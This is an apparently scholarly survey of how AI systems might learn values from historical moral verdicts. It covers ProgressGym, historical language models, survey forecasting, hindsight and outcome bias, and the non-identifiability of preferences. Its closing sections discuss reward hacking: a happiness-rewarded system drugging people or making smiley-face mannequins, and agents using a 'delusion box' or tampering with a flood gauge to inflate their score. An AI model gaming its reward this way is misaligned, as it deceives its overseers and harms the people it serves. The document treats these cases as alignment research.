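*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls the general problem "performative target shift", meaning that a system's actions change the values people later judge it by. In the paper's example, years of dealing with AI systems may make people more willing to let such systems act on their own. If the dam adviser had shaped the town's opinions for a decade, a new survey of residents would partly measure the adviser's influence.

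### Moral associations in old books

Researchers have tried to detect moral change in texts without asking anyone for a verdict. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, started with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns any sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for exactly the same direction. For each action, they took a question and two opposite answers and computed

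bias = cos(question, "Yes, you should") − cos(question, "No, you should not")

They averaged this score over ten forms of question, such as "Is it okay to …?" and "Should I …?". A higher score means the text links the action more closely with approval.

The team then retrained the encoder on texts from different periods, including Reuters news and digitised books from the British Library, and ranked the same actions each time. In this selection, rank 1 is the most approved action, and the lowest rank shown in the full comparison is 125.

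| Action | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–1799 | Books 1800–1899 | News 1987 | News 1996–97 | News 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill people | 75 | 98 | 122 | 107 | 123 | 84 |
| Steal money | 103 | 104 | 112 | 102 | 122 | 101 |
| Divorce my wife | 47 | 28 | 123 | 123 | 115 | 125 |
| Go to church | 110 | 73 | 57 | 94 | 19 | 27 |
| Be moral | 19 | 32 | 113 | 27 | 68 | 53 |

Schramowski and colleagues read several of the shifts as moral change. For example, "become a good parent" ranked first in the news of 1996–97 and ninth in that of 2008–09, while going to work and going to school rose, and they conclude that parenthood had lost some importance. But other results in the table are reasons to be cautious about such readings. Going to church ranks near the bottom in the books of 1510 to 1699, although English law required it for much of that period. In the same books, "torture my friend"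 has the third-highest score and "drink water" is among the five lowest, which is unlikely to reflect what people believed at the time.

Several things other than morals changed between the samples. The 1987 news has about 107,000 sentences and the nineteenth-century books about 230 million, and newspapers and books discuss different things. Some actions never appear in a given source. For example, "trust a machine" does not appear in the books of 1510 to 1699, but the method still ranks it 97th, presumably because of what the encoder learned from modern text before it was retrained. Adding pleasant words can also raise the score. In the original encoder, "harm people" scored −0.058, but "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored +0.019. The team concedes that its rankings of quite different actions are questionable, because eating animal products was ranked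 as worse than killing people.

*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) describes a related method that measures separately whether a period's texts treat something as a moral matter and whether they express approval of it. For slavery, which the paper uses as an example, a single score would blur the difference between a shift from indifference to debate and a shift from approval to condemnation.

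### ProgressGym

Tracing past moral change would be more useful if a system could learn from it how values change. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built a set of data, models and tests for this purpose. Their aim, which they call "progress alignment", is to develop methods that learn how moral progress happens and carry it forward. Tianyi Qiu was also the lead author of *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which came later.

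The team collected 38 gigabytes of text dated between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers, legal documents and speeches. For each of the nine centuries from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they further trained two versions of Meta's language model Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on that century's text. They then taught each model to answer questions, using about 3,000 examples chosen to contain no moral opinions or signs of any period. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of their centuries.

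The team measured each model's values by asking it 5,104 questions. They started with 1,868 questions from existing moral and worldview questionnaires and had language models write variations. In one question, a student has missed an assignment and can either accept this or tell the professor a false story about a family tragedy. The answers yield 19 numbers for each model, such as how far it favours honesty, loyalty or a traditional view of the world. Two models have similar values if the cosine similarity of their 19 numbers is high.

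There are three tasks, and each moves forward a century at a time.

- In PG-Follow, an AI model learns from the answers of each century's stand-in and scores according to how similar its values are to that stand-in's. The maximum is 8.
- PG-Predict gives the AI model the same information but rewards similarity to later centuries. The maximum is 45.
- PG-Coevolve lets the influence run both ways. The team trains a simulated population partly on the AI model's answers and partly on those of the next century's stand-in, then scores the population by the PG-Predict rule.

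The PG-Predict rule in effect measures progress by how closely a model resembles people who lived later. At every step, the scorer compares the model with each century. For each century, it takes the highest similarity to that century or any later one, and then it adds these numbers up. If there were only three centuries, a model with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, from earliest to latest, would score 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0. A model with similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 would score 0.9 three times, or 2.7.

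Qiu and colleagues tested two families of method. A lifelong method retrains the model on the current century's preferences at every step. An extrapolative method projects those preferences into the future and trains on the projection. Each preference is +1 if the stand-in favours the first of two answers and −1 if it favours the second. According to the formula in the paper's appendix, the first-order version extends a straight line through the preferences of the last two centuries. If the sixteenth-century model chose +1 and the seventeenth-century model −1, the projection for the eighteenth is −3, so the training data contain the preference for the second answer three times. The limit is five copies. The second-order version fits a curve through the last three centuries and projects two centuries ahead.

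Both families can use RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They can also build on the previous century's model or start afresh for each century. Where the team ran both of these variants, the table gives the better result.

| Method | PG-Follow, RLHF / DPO | PG-Predict, RLHF / DPO | PG-Coevolve, RLHF / DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
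| Lifelong | 4.275 / 7.034 | 23.251 / 31.683 | 38.645 / 36.650 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.238 / 6.947 | 27.156 / 31.328 | failed / 36.538 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.753 / 6.678 | 29.489 / 30.073 | failed / 38.959 |

With DPO, the lifelong method did best on PG-Predict, although it makes no predictions. Extrapolation helped with RLHF, but its best RLHF score was still below every DPO score. In PG-Coevolve, the second-order method came first, 0.3 points out of 45 ahead of the lifelong method with RLHF. The two failures happened because repeated training left the model unable to follow instructions, and similar breakdowns lowered other RLHF scores. The team ran these tests only on the smaller models and calls the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". The published table has no score for a model without retraining, so it is hard to say whether 31.7 out of 45 is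 good.

The models standing in for past centuries are a bigger problem than the scores. Llama 3 had already been trained on a vast amount of modern text, and further training on one century's texts does not remove that influence. Asked about the relation between God and the King, the thirteenth-century model answers that "in many monarchies" people regard the King as appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject. The cleaning process added more modern influence, because the team used another recent language model, Mistral-7B, to correct scanning errors and turn old English and foreign passages into modern English. Their sample document for 1269, a work about Francis of Assisi, is an English translation with a modern transcriber's note. On some groups of values, the models for all nine centuries gave much the same answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest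 that basic morality has been fairly stable, but it could also be that all nine models are still largely Llama 3. The team acknowledges that the models seem to have only a limited ability to reflect historical values, and that nearly all the texts are in English.

In the published pseudocode for the third task, PG-Coevolve, the AI model learns from each century's original stand-in, not from the population it has been influencing. If the team's program works the same way, the people the AI model influences never influence it in return, so the test omits half of the loop that causes lock-in.

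Finally, extrapolation can strengthen or weaken existing preferences, but it can't invent a moral idea. Someone projecting medieval opinion forward would not arrive at the concept of informed consent. The team counts this as a foundational difficulty, since new concepts seem to have driven much of the moral change in history. *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, an undated and unsuccessful funding request by Qiu, lists other routes, such as having AI systems reason about moral philosophy or question people as Socrates did.

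### Models trained only on old text

A later survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), places ProgressGym among efforts to keep AI systems responsive to gradual changes in norms. The closest technical progress since then has come from training historical models from scratch, so that they learn nothing from later periods. As *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) puts it, such a model has "no posterior knowledge to suppress", unlike a modern model told to imitate the past.

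*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes an early example, GPT-1914, a model with 774 million parameters trained on books from 1880 to 1914 at an estimated cost of $1,440. It reproduced the style of the period much better than a current model did, but its passages made less sense. For example, it wrote in a passage on photography that an exposure "must not exceed one second at least".

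The shortage of old text limits such models. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913, or about 7.5 tokens per parameter. Keeping later material out also takes work, because scanned books can have wrong dates or introductions added later. Luo and colleagues filtered their texts by date and wrote a test of 2,344 historical events, partly to check the model for knowledge from after its cutoff. They also limited the vocabulary in its question-answering training to words found in their historical sources.

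Other projects use languages besides English. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a historical cutoff. Such models could help with ProgressGym's dependence on English sources, but studying moral change requires a series of models with different cutoffs. Nobody appears to have rerun the ProgressGym tasks on these models.

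*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) asks such a model for moral verdicts. The model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1930. The paper uses 12 situations chosen to make sense both in 1930 and today. Participants can question the model about anything they like before predicting whether it will label each situation good, bad or neither, and why. This tests how well people can understand a moral outlook that is not their own. It does not show that the model's outlook matches that of people in 1930, because a prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's answer.

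*Chronologic* (2026) takes up that second problem. It tests whether a model can reply as a particular kind of person would have, such as "an Indian historian in the 1920s", with an answer that is accurate and suits both the person's social position and the style of the time. The paper warns that written records are a biased sample of the past, and that combining them in one model may obscure the differences between people even more. A model of 1913 would have learned much more about evictions from landowners, officials and newspaper editors than from tenants, who left fewer books.

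### Forecasting survey answers

Opinion surveys have a shorter history, but they record what ordinary people said and when. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) tested whether language models can predict how survey answers will change. The test uses the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972. The paper is a preprint dated 23 February 2026 and has apparently not been peer-reviewed.

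In the main test, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct received results up to 2010 for 16 questions, on matters such as abortion, the death penalty, trust in other people and spending on health, and had to predict the percentage giving the more liberal answer in 2024. Its forecasts were wrong by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for a baseline that repeated the 2010 figure. The preprint's introduction claims a 2.2-fold gain and its conclusion a 1.44-fold one. The published figures for the 16 questions support the smaller number. They also show two forecasts in the wrong direction, although the text mentions only one.

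Even the smaller gain needs some qualification, because opinions had moved so far since 2010 that almost any method that continued existing trends in the right direction could beat one that assumed no change. Ghenis also acknowledges that the model's training text, which ran to September 2021, may have included survey results from well after 2010. In that case, the model was forecasting only a few years ahead. It usually underestimated how far opinion would move. For example, it predicted that support for abortion for any reason would rise from 44% to 46%, but it rose to 60%.

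A cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training ended in October 2023, before anyone had collected the 2024 answers. The share of Americans saying that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are "not wrong at all" had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% interval from 66% to 72%. The survey result was 54.7%. Repeating the 2021 figure would have halved the error. This survey question is not among the 16 in the main test, so the miss does not affect the average of 6.4.

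Some of the fall may come from a change in how the survey was conducted. Interviewers visited homes until 2020. The 2021 round combined web, telephone and personal interviews, and by Ghenis's account the 2022 and 2024 rounds relied mainly on the web. People may admit to unpopular opinions more readily online than to an interviewer, and the survey's organisers have published no adjustment for the change. The change of method makes it hard to compare 2024 with 2018, when the figure was 57%. But it doesn't readily explain the drop of about six points from 61% in 2022, because Ghenis lists the same method for 2022 and 2024. A separate Gallup polling series also declined somewhat. Support for abortion kept rising through the same changes, so the new method did not push every answer in a conservative direction.

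The share fell among Democrats, independents and Republicans, and by ten points among people under 30. The drop could be a brief reaction to a bitter election year or the start of a longer decline. Ghenis calls it noise that alignment should not follow in the discussion section, but writes in the conclusion that nobody yet knows. A forecaster who treats every reversal as noise will always conclude that the old trend has survived.

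### A trend is not an improvement

Even with perfect forecasts, a system would know what people in 2100 will think of the dam but not whether they will be right. Moral opinion can get worse. The Atlantic slave trade had grown enormously in the century before 1750, so someone extrapolating from European practice at that time would have predicted more slavery. A method that rewards resemblance to later centuries would have penalized a model for objecting to slavery too early.

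Qiu and colleagues say their approach is neutral about values because it makes no assumption about the direction of progress. It is neutral in the sense that they don't specify which opinions are better, but calling later values progress is itself a moral claim. People in every age find this claim easy to accept because they judge the past by their present standards, so history usually seems to have been heading towards their own views. People in a society that had recently become crueller could also see its history as progress.

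Defenders of forecasting can point out that some moral change looks like learning. Ghenis mentions the idea of an expanding circle of moral concern, from kin to tribe to nation to humanity. There is more reason to let the later view guide a system if people dropped the earlier one because they discovered that the facts behind it were false or heard from those it harmed, but not if they changed because of propaganda, fashion or a shift in who held power. A forecast that accurately predicts both kinds of change gives no way to tell them apart.

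In response, Ghenis proposes conditional forecasts, which predict what people would think if they were prosperous, well informed and free to deliberate without manipulation, rather than what they will think in 2050. In the 2024 survey, 67% of the richest quarter of respondents accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the poorest quarter. Ghenis takes this as a hint of how opinion might change as people get richer, though he concedes that education or city life could explain the gap. It would also be odd to treat the opinions of the rich as what everyone would think without poverty. Rich people have interests of their own, and their views on who should pay for the dam may reflect what they own as much as their freedom from poverty.

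*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a much older proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the conditions explicit. It suggests that a very powerful AI system should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The system would act where these improved wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man wants a diamond and may choose one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's sense, the man's volition is for box B even though he decided on A.

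Coherent extrapolated volition and forecasting can therefore give different answers about the same people. If a power company spends ten years persuading the town that the valley is worthless, a good forecast will include the resulting change in opinion. Yudkowsky's method should exclude it, because residents who knew more would recognise that the company's claims were false. The method could also produce a view that no future generation will hold, if people never learn the relevant facts.

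On the other hand, anyone can check a forecast, and the 2024 survey showed that GPT-4o's was wrong. No survey can measure what humanity would want under ideal conditions, so a system that gets this wrong can't be corrected in the same way. The answer may also depend heavily on details that Yudkowsky's description leaves open, such as which facts people learn first and whose company they grow up in. Even the improved people might not agree on much. The reader's objection to Rohin Shah's imagined experiments applies here too, since the improved person may be too different from the original to represent their wishes.

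In practice, designers have only the opinions that people have expressed. Ghenis argues that forecasts should inform democratic decisions but should not override what people want now without their mandate, regardless of whether or how a system updates its aim. Dated judgements show that opinion changed but rarely why, so the most useful historical evidence for the idealised question would be cases in which people changed their minds and explained what had persuaded them, whether a new fact, an argument, or the testimony of someone they had never listened to before.

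## What verdicts on past events leave undetermined

Suppose every verdict in the river town's archive stated what the judge really thought. A value model fitted to those verdicts could still go wrong, because a verdict on a past event depends on more than the judge's values. The judge usually knows how the event ended, has to guess what would have happened otherwise, and chose to write about this event over others.

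### Knowing how it ended

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper) measured how knowing an outcome changes how likely people think it was. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of a real but unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read no ending. Four other groups each read the same passage plus a sentence that stated a different ending as fact. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage. These are the averages for one set of 100 students.

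| Ending | Estimate by readers told no ending | Estimate by readers told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The estimate rose in all 24 comparisons of this kind across six such tests, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Readers who believed the British had won thought it important that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", much more so than readers who believed the Gurkas had won.

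In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and had to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of readers who did not know it. Students who knew an ending also thought that others should have seen it coming. In a third experiment, where students guessed what uninformed students had answered, knowing an ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

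Some of the increase could be reasonable learning from the outcome. Fischhoff notes that someone who had already seen several such wars would be right to raise their estimate of the Gurkas' chances after another Gurka victory. But this can't easily explain the second and third experiments, where participants had to answer without using what they had learned from the ending. Replications are mixed, so the size of the bias is less certain than 24 rises out of 24 would suggest. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists a success from 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures from 2024 and 2025.

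Hindsight bias seems to have affected at least one famous verdict. Fischhoff's later essay *Hindsight bias* credits Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor with showing how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander, Husband Kimmel, for missing warnings buried in noise before the attack. A value model trained on such verdicts would learn to condemn officials for overlooking signals that only became clear afterwards.

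### Good decisions and good luck

Outcomes affect verdicts even when everyone agrees on the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 medical cases. In one, a man of 55 has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when they were told the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they were told the man died.

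Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. In nearly half the pairs, a student gave both versions the same rating, often because they remembered their earlier answer. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said outcomes should not count. Four of the eight were sure they had ignored outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy their own answer from the other. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death, a larger gap than in the original study, though this comes from a single scenario. Unlike the original students, most of these participants thought the outcome *should* count. Only 44 leaned towards thinking it should not, and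 they too rated the decision higher after a success.

Judging a decision partly by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey note that a judge who doesn't know what the physician knew can treat a death as weak evidence that the physician overlooked something. This reasoning didn't apply to their participants, who had all the information the physician had, but it would often apply to the writers in a town's archive, who seldom knew everything the council had known.

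There is also a philosophical reason to hesitate to call the effect a mistake. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced the term "moral luck" in a pair of 1976 papers for cases in which people are judged partly by things outside their control. Nagel describes a driver who has neglected his brakes and kills a child who runs into the road. An equally careless driver who meets no child receives only mild criticism. It seems unfair to judge people for what they could not control, but Nagel saw that their characters and circumstances are largely luck too, so consistently refusing to judge them for luck would leave almost nothing to judge. Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who deserts his family for his art. Williams thinks only success as a painter could justify this choice to the man himself, who can't know beforehand whether he will succeed.

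The ratings are consistent with Williams being right or wrong, so a designer can't decide from them alone whether to remove the effect of outcomes from the data. Removing it may discard part of what people value if he is right, but leaving it in teaches the system to confuse bad luck with bad judgement if he is wrong.

### Twenty towns and one failed dam

Suppose twenty towns each build the same kind of dam on the same kind of ground. Each council reads the same engineer's report, which gives the dam a 5% chance of failing, and accepts the risk. Nineteen dams hold and one collapses. Historians call the nineteen decisions sound and the other one reckless. A value model fitted to these verdicts is trained on nineteen decisions labelled good and one labelled bad, although all twenty councils made the same decision on the same evidence.

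What the model learns from this depends on how the researchers describe the cases. If the descriptions include the collapse, it can learn that collapses are bad, which is true but isn't enough to decide whether a council should take the risk. If they include only what the councils knew, the twenty cases are identical, and the model can do no better than give "good" a probability of 95%. That number is only the proportion of dams that held, although it looks like strong approval of the risk. It would be the same whether the collapse killed three people or three thousand.

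The descriptions may also contain an irrelevant detail that singles out the unlucky town, such as a mayor who was a retired butcher. Predicting 95% for every town gives an average logarithmic penalty of about 0.20. A model can bring the penalty close to zero by learning to predict the bad outcome from this detail, so training rewards it for doing so.

The way out is to ask separately how good or bad each outcome is and how likely it is. With U for the value of an outcome, the value of building is then

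0.95 · U(dam holds) + 0.05 · U(dam collapses)

Suppose twenty town councils each build a dam that has a 5% chance of collapse. If a working dam is worth 10 and a collapse −100, the expected value of building is 4.5, and all twenty councils decided well. If a collapse is worth −300, the expected value is −5.5, and all twenty decided badly. In both cases, the verdict on a council doesn't depend on whether its dam collapsed. But a historian who writes "it was a terrible mistake" rarely says whether this refers to the decision or the disaster, and fitting a model to the sentence won't show which was meant.

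### What would have happened otherwise

A verdict on the dam also compares it with something. In a simple form, a judge approves of the dam if

U(what happened) > U(what the judge thinks would have happened without it)

A verdict on a past event compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and only the first of these took place. Suppose two historians agree that a dam forced 300 families to move and that losing a home is a serious harm. One approves of the dam, believing that without it the levees would have given way in the next great flood. The other condemns it, believing that they would have held. Their values are identical, but a value model given only the event and the two verdicts will record a moral disagreement, and an aggregation rule may then produce a needless compromise.

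Nobody can settle such a dispute by looking at what happened, because history ran only once. Fischhoff asks who could refute a claim that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s had been zero, 7%, or 98.6%. Events have disproved only an estimate of 100%. He quotes the economic historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians give "an appearance of inevitability" to the existing order by focusing on the forces that won. A record written this way contains few alternatives for a model to learn from.

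Simulations could supply the missing alternatives, but learning what would have happened may also skew judges' verdicts. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chooses a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision at 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and at 9.3 when they learned that he would have won. His odds and the $200 he received were the same in both cases. A judge who watches one simulated future in which the levees happen to hold might likewise rate the dam lower. Showing judges a range of simulated futures, with their probabilities, would give a fairer comparison.

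### Who wrote, and about what

Even a large archive contains verdicts on only some events. Baron and Hershey remark that people do not usually set up a commission of inquiry into a decision that turned out well. If someone wrote a verdict on every dam that failed but on only one in ten of those that held, the archive would contain about two favourable verdicts and one unfavourable one for the twenty towns. A model trained on those verdicts would learn that about a third of such decisions are bad, although only 5% of them ended badly.

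Researchers can correct for this if they know how likely each kind of event was to enter the record. In the example, they could count each favourable verdict ten times. The method fails when some people's verdicts had no chance of surviving, because the record then contains none of their verdicts to count.

Ancient history has many such gaps. In *Fireside Friday, June 23, 2023 (On Historical Judgement)*, a post on the history blog ACOUP, the historian Bret Devereaux points out that Carthage left so little writing that its history depends heavily on Greek and Roman authors. Many members of the Greek elite admired Sparta, but most people who lived there had terrible lives, and elite writers took little notice of them. Counting ancient opinions of Sparta would therefore mostly measure the views of men who would never have been slaves there.

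The post is mainly about whether historians should judge the past at all. Devereaux rejects the common belief that they should give no verdicts, or only those that people of the time would have given. He argues that a historian should first set out the facts as impartially as possible, then give a judgement and state the standard used. Earlier historians judged too, but often without mentioning their values. Johann Gustav Droysen and William Tarn, who lived in imperial monarchies, admired Alexander the Great's imperial monarchy and assumed their readers would share the values behind that admiration.

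The same person or society can be judged differently by different standards. Octavian, who became the emperor Augustus, was effective because he succeeded in his aim of rebuilding the Roman state around his own rule, but this does not settle whether anyone should admire him. Sparta looks good by the values of many Greek aristocrats and very bad by the well-being of its typical inhabitant. A dataset that records only "good" or "bad" omits which standard was used.

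Devereaux's advice suggests recording each verdict with the standard used to reach it. A value model could then estimate p(j | s, k), the probability of verdict j on case s under standard k. In the dam case, it might predict approval if the standard is total income and disapproval if it is how the poorest families fared. These records would be much more informative, but the system could not act until someone had chosen a standard or decided how to weigh several.

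### The same behaviour, many sets of values

The problems described so far come from gaps and distortions in the record. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show that a deeper problem would remain even if the record were complete and accurate.

People's actions seem to reveal what they want only to someone who already knows how they choose. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, gives the example of a chess move that could be a blunder, a kindness to a child or an attempt to hustle an opponent. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) states the problem formally. A policy, π, is a rule that gives a person's action in every situation. A reward function, R, says how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's skill, biases and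 mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π.

The two researchers suppose that an observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, which is more than any archive could provide. Even then, every reward function R fits, because a planner can ignore R and still produce π.

Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that scientists often use to resolve this kind of ambiguity, doesn't help here. Suppose the true pair for the town is (p, R). The table gives four other pairs that fit the same behaviour.

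| Pair | How the town chooses | What it wants | What a system maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | It follows π whatever it wants | Nothing | Anything at all, since every action scores 0 |
| (p_g, R_π) | It always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Exactly what it does: 1 for that action, 0 for any other | Copy the town, mistakes included |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | It always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything except what it does: −1 for that action, 0 for any other | Whatever the town would never do |
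| (−p, −R) | It plans as if its wants were reversed | The opposite of its real values | Work against the town |

The last pair fits because the researchers define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of its input before planning, so −p given −R does what p does given R.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R in any pair that fits generates the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The first three pairs in the table can be produced by the policy plus a few extra lines of program, so they are close to the minimum. The program for the fourth is only two minus signs longer than the one for the true pair, so simplicity can hardly distinguish the town's values from their opposite.

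The proofs of these statements apply to programming languages that can briefly express the few operations involved. The researchers argue, but don't prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the first three because it has to describe human irrationality in detail, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and some people change theirs after hearing an argument. The problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on this argument about complexity.

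For pure prediction, none of this would matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same result, compares it with two physical theories that make identical predictions, where either will do. But a system that acts on the town's values will do opposite things depending on which pair it chooses. Dewey's agent, which weighs many candidate utility functions by their probability, can't escape by hedging. If it starts with equal belief in the true pair and the reversed one, no observation will ever shift the balance, and the two sets of values cancel out:

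½ · R + ½ · (−R) = 0

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the reversal with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand that only one unlikely combination of cards could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be convinced by his confidence that she will. Watching her in other games would seem to show which explanation is right, but only to an observer who already makes assumptions about how people like Alice think.

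The researchers call such assumptions normative, meaning that they define what counts as wanting something or making a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. People largely agree about each other's aims and errors, which the researchers attribute to shared assumptions of this kind. The result is therefore no reason to give up on learning values, but someone has to choose the assumptions.

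### Whether stated verdicts do better

Writing a verdict is formally an action, so a judge's values still have to be inferred from it, even though it appears to state them directly. A judge might write "the eviction was wrong" because he disapproves of the eviction, because he approves but fears the tenants, or because he always says the opposite of what he thinks.

In practice, verdicts help a great deal, because the modest assumption that people usually mean what they say rules out the reversed values. Everyone makes this assumption in ordinary conversation, and the datasets of verdicts depend on it too. But it doesn't separate the values in a sincere verdict from the errors. The ratings of the heart operation fit a person who cares only about good decisions but is biased by the outcome. They fit equally well with a person who makes no error and thinks that a physician whose patient dies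 deserves a worse verdict. These are two different pairs of planner and reward, and the verdict a model should give on the unlucky town depends on which pair is right.

The obvious next step is to ask the judges, but their answers may be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's assessments of their own values and rationality change with things as trivial as the order of the questions, and the four students were wrong to think they had ignored the outcome.

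In a research agenda published on LessWrong in 2019, Armstrong proposed a set of normative assumptions to fill the gap. He starts from what he calls partial preferences, the small comparisons people make in their mental models of the world. A resident may picture the valley with and without the reservoir and feel that it would be worse with the reservoir because the cemetery would be lost. The system would treat that comparison as part of her values, translate it into its own more accurate model of the world, and combine it with many others into one utility function. Where the comparisons conflict, it would use her meta-preferences, which are her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be less spiteful.

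The main addition to the data for learning from verdicts is the comparison behind each verdict. If the system knew that one historian had imagined the levees failing and the other had imagined them holding, it could infer that they disagreed about floods, not evictions. Meta-preferences could deal with luck in a similar way. If a judge believes that nobody should blame a council for bad luck, the system has a reason to discount his harsh verdict on the twentieth town.

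The agenda is a plan rather than a working method, and its first step may be the hardest. A system would have to infer the mental model behind a remark, which requires a good theory of how people think. A dead historian can't answer questions about what he had in mind. People's views about how to reason are also not always wise, and a system that followed them literally could make their values worse. Following those views may not even remove the effect of luck, since most participants in the study by Aiyer and colleagues said a decision's outcome ought to count.

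## Hibbard's design for having people rate simulated futures

Living people can answer questions about their verdicts, and a simulation could show them the town's future with and without the dam. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, designed an AI system around this possibility. The system would predict possible futures resulting from its actions and score each one using ratings from models of people. He developed the design after a long argument about a simpler idea.

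### A machine that recognises happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued against controlling very intelligent machines with laws, because laws are ambiguous and such a machine could act like "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give the machines emotions instead. A fairly simple system would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the finished recogniser into a more powerful system, to reward that system when people were happy and penalise it when they were unhappy. The more powerful system would also learn to predict people's future happiness and use those predictions to guide its behaviour.

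Hibbard already saw that maximising average happiness might reward a machine for letting unhappy people die. He preferred the example of a mother, who values each child and puts her effort where it is needed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the system could get its reward without making anyone happy, by drugging people or replacing them with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Soares makes the same objection with cheap animatronic figures. The recogniser counts things that look happy regardless of their size or moral worth, so the system would make them as small and easy to produce as it could.

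On a mailing list, Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent system would have a rich model of the world, in which happiness goes with family, food, freedom and friends. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. By 2006, Yudkowsky's example had become a galaxy covered in molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this example contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

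The contradiction disappears if the recogniser and the planner are separate systems. The planner's model of the world may distinguish a smiley face from a person, but if the recogniser rewards both, nothing leads the planner to favour the person. A better model would only help the planner find more ways to trigger the recogniser.

Hibbard also expected the recogniser to be more accurate than any human. Yudkowsky replies in *Magical Categories* that training examples can't guarantee this. Photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats fit both a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles and a rule that doesn't. People reject the smiley faces by drawing on everything they care about, most of which played no part in labelling the photographs. Similarly, pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off life support is murder. Even a machine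 with a perfect recogniser of human smiles could still fix real faces in a permanent smile.

Hibbard eventually gave up the idea. He titled a 2012 note *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, and in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) he accepts that the system might alter people to make them express more happiness.

### Scoring the world instead of the sensors

An agent can also cheat by interfering with its own senses. In a 1954 experiment, a rat pressed a bar that sent current into the reward centre of its brain. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave artificial agents a similar opportunity, a "delusion box" that lets an agent choose what it observes, and argued that agents trained by reward would use it. If the dam adviser's score came straight from a flood gauge, the adviser could raise its score by making the gauge read low.

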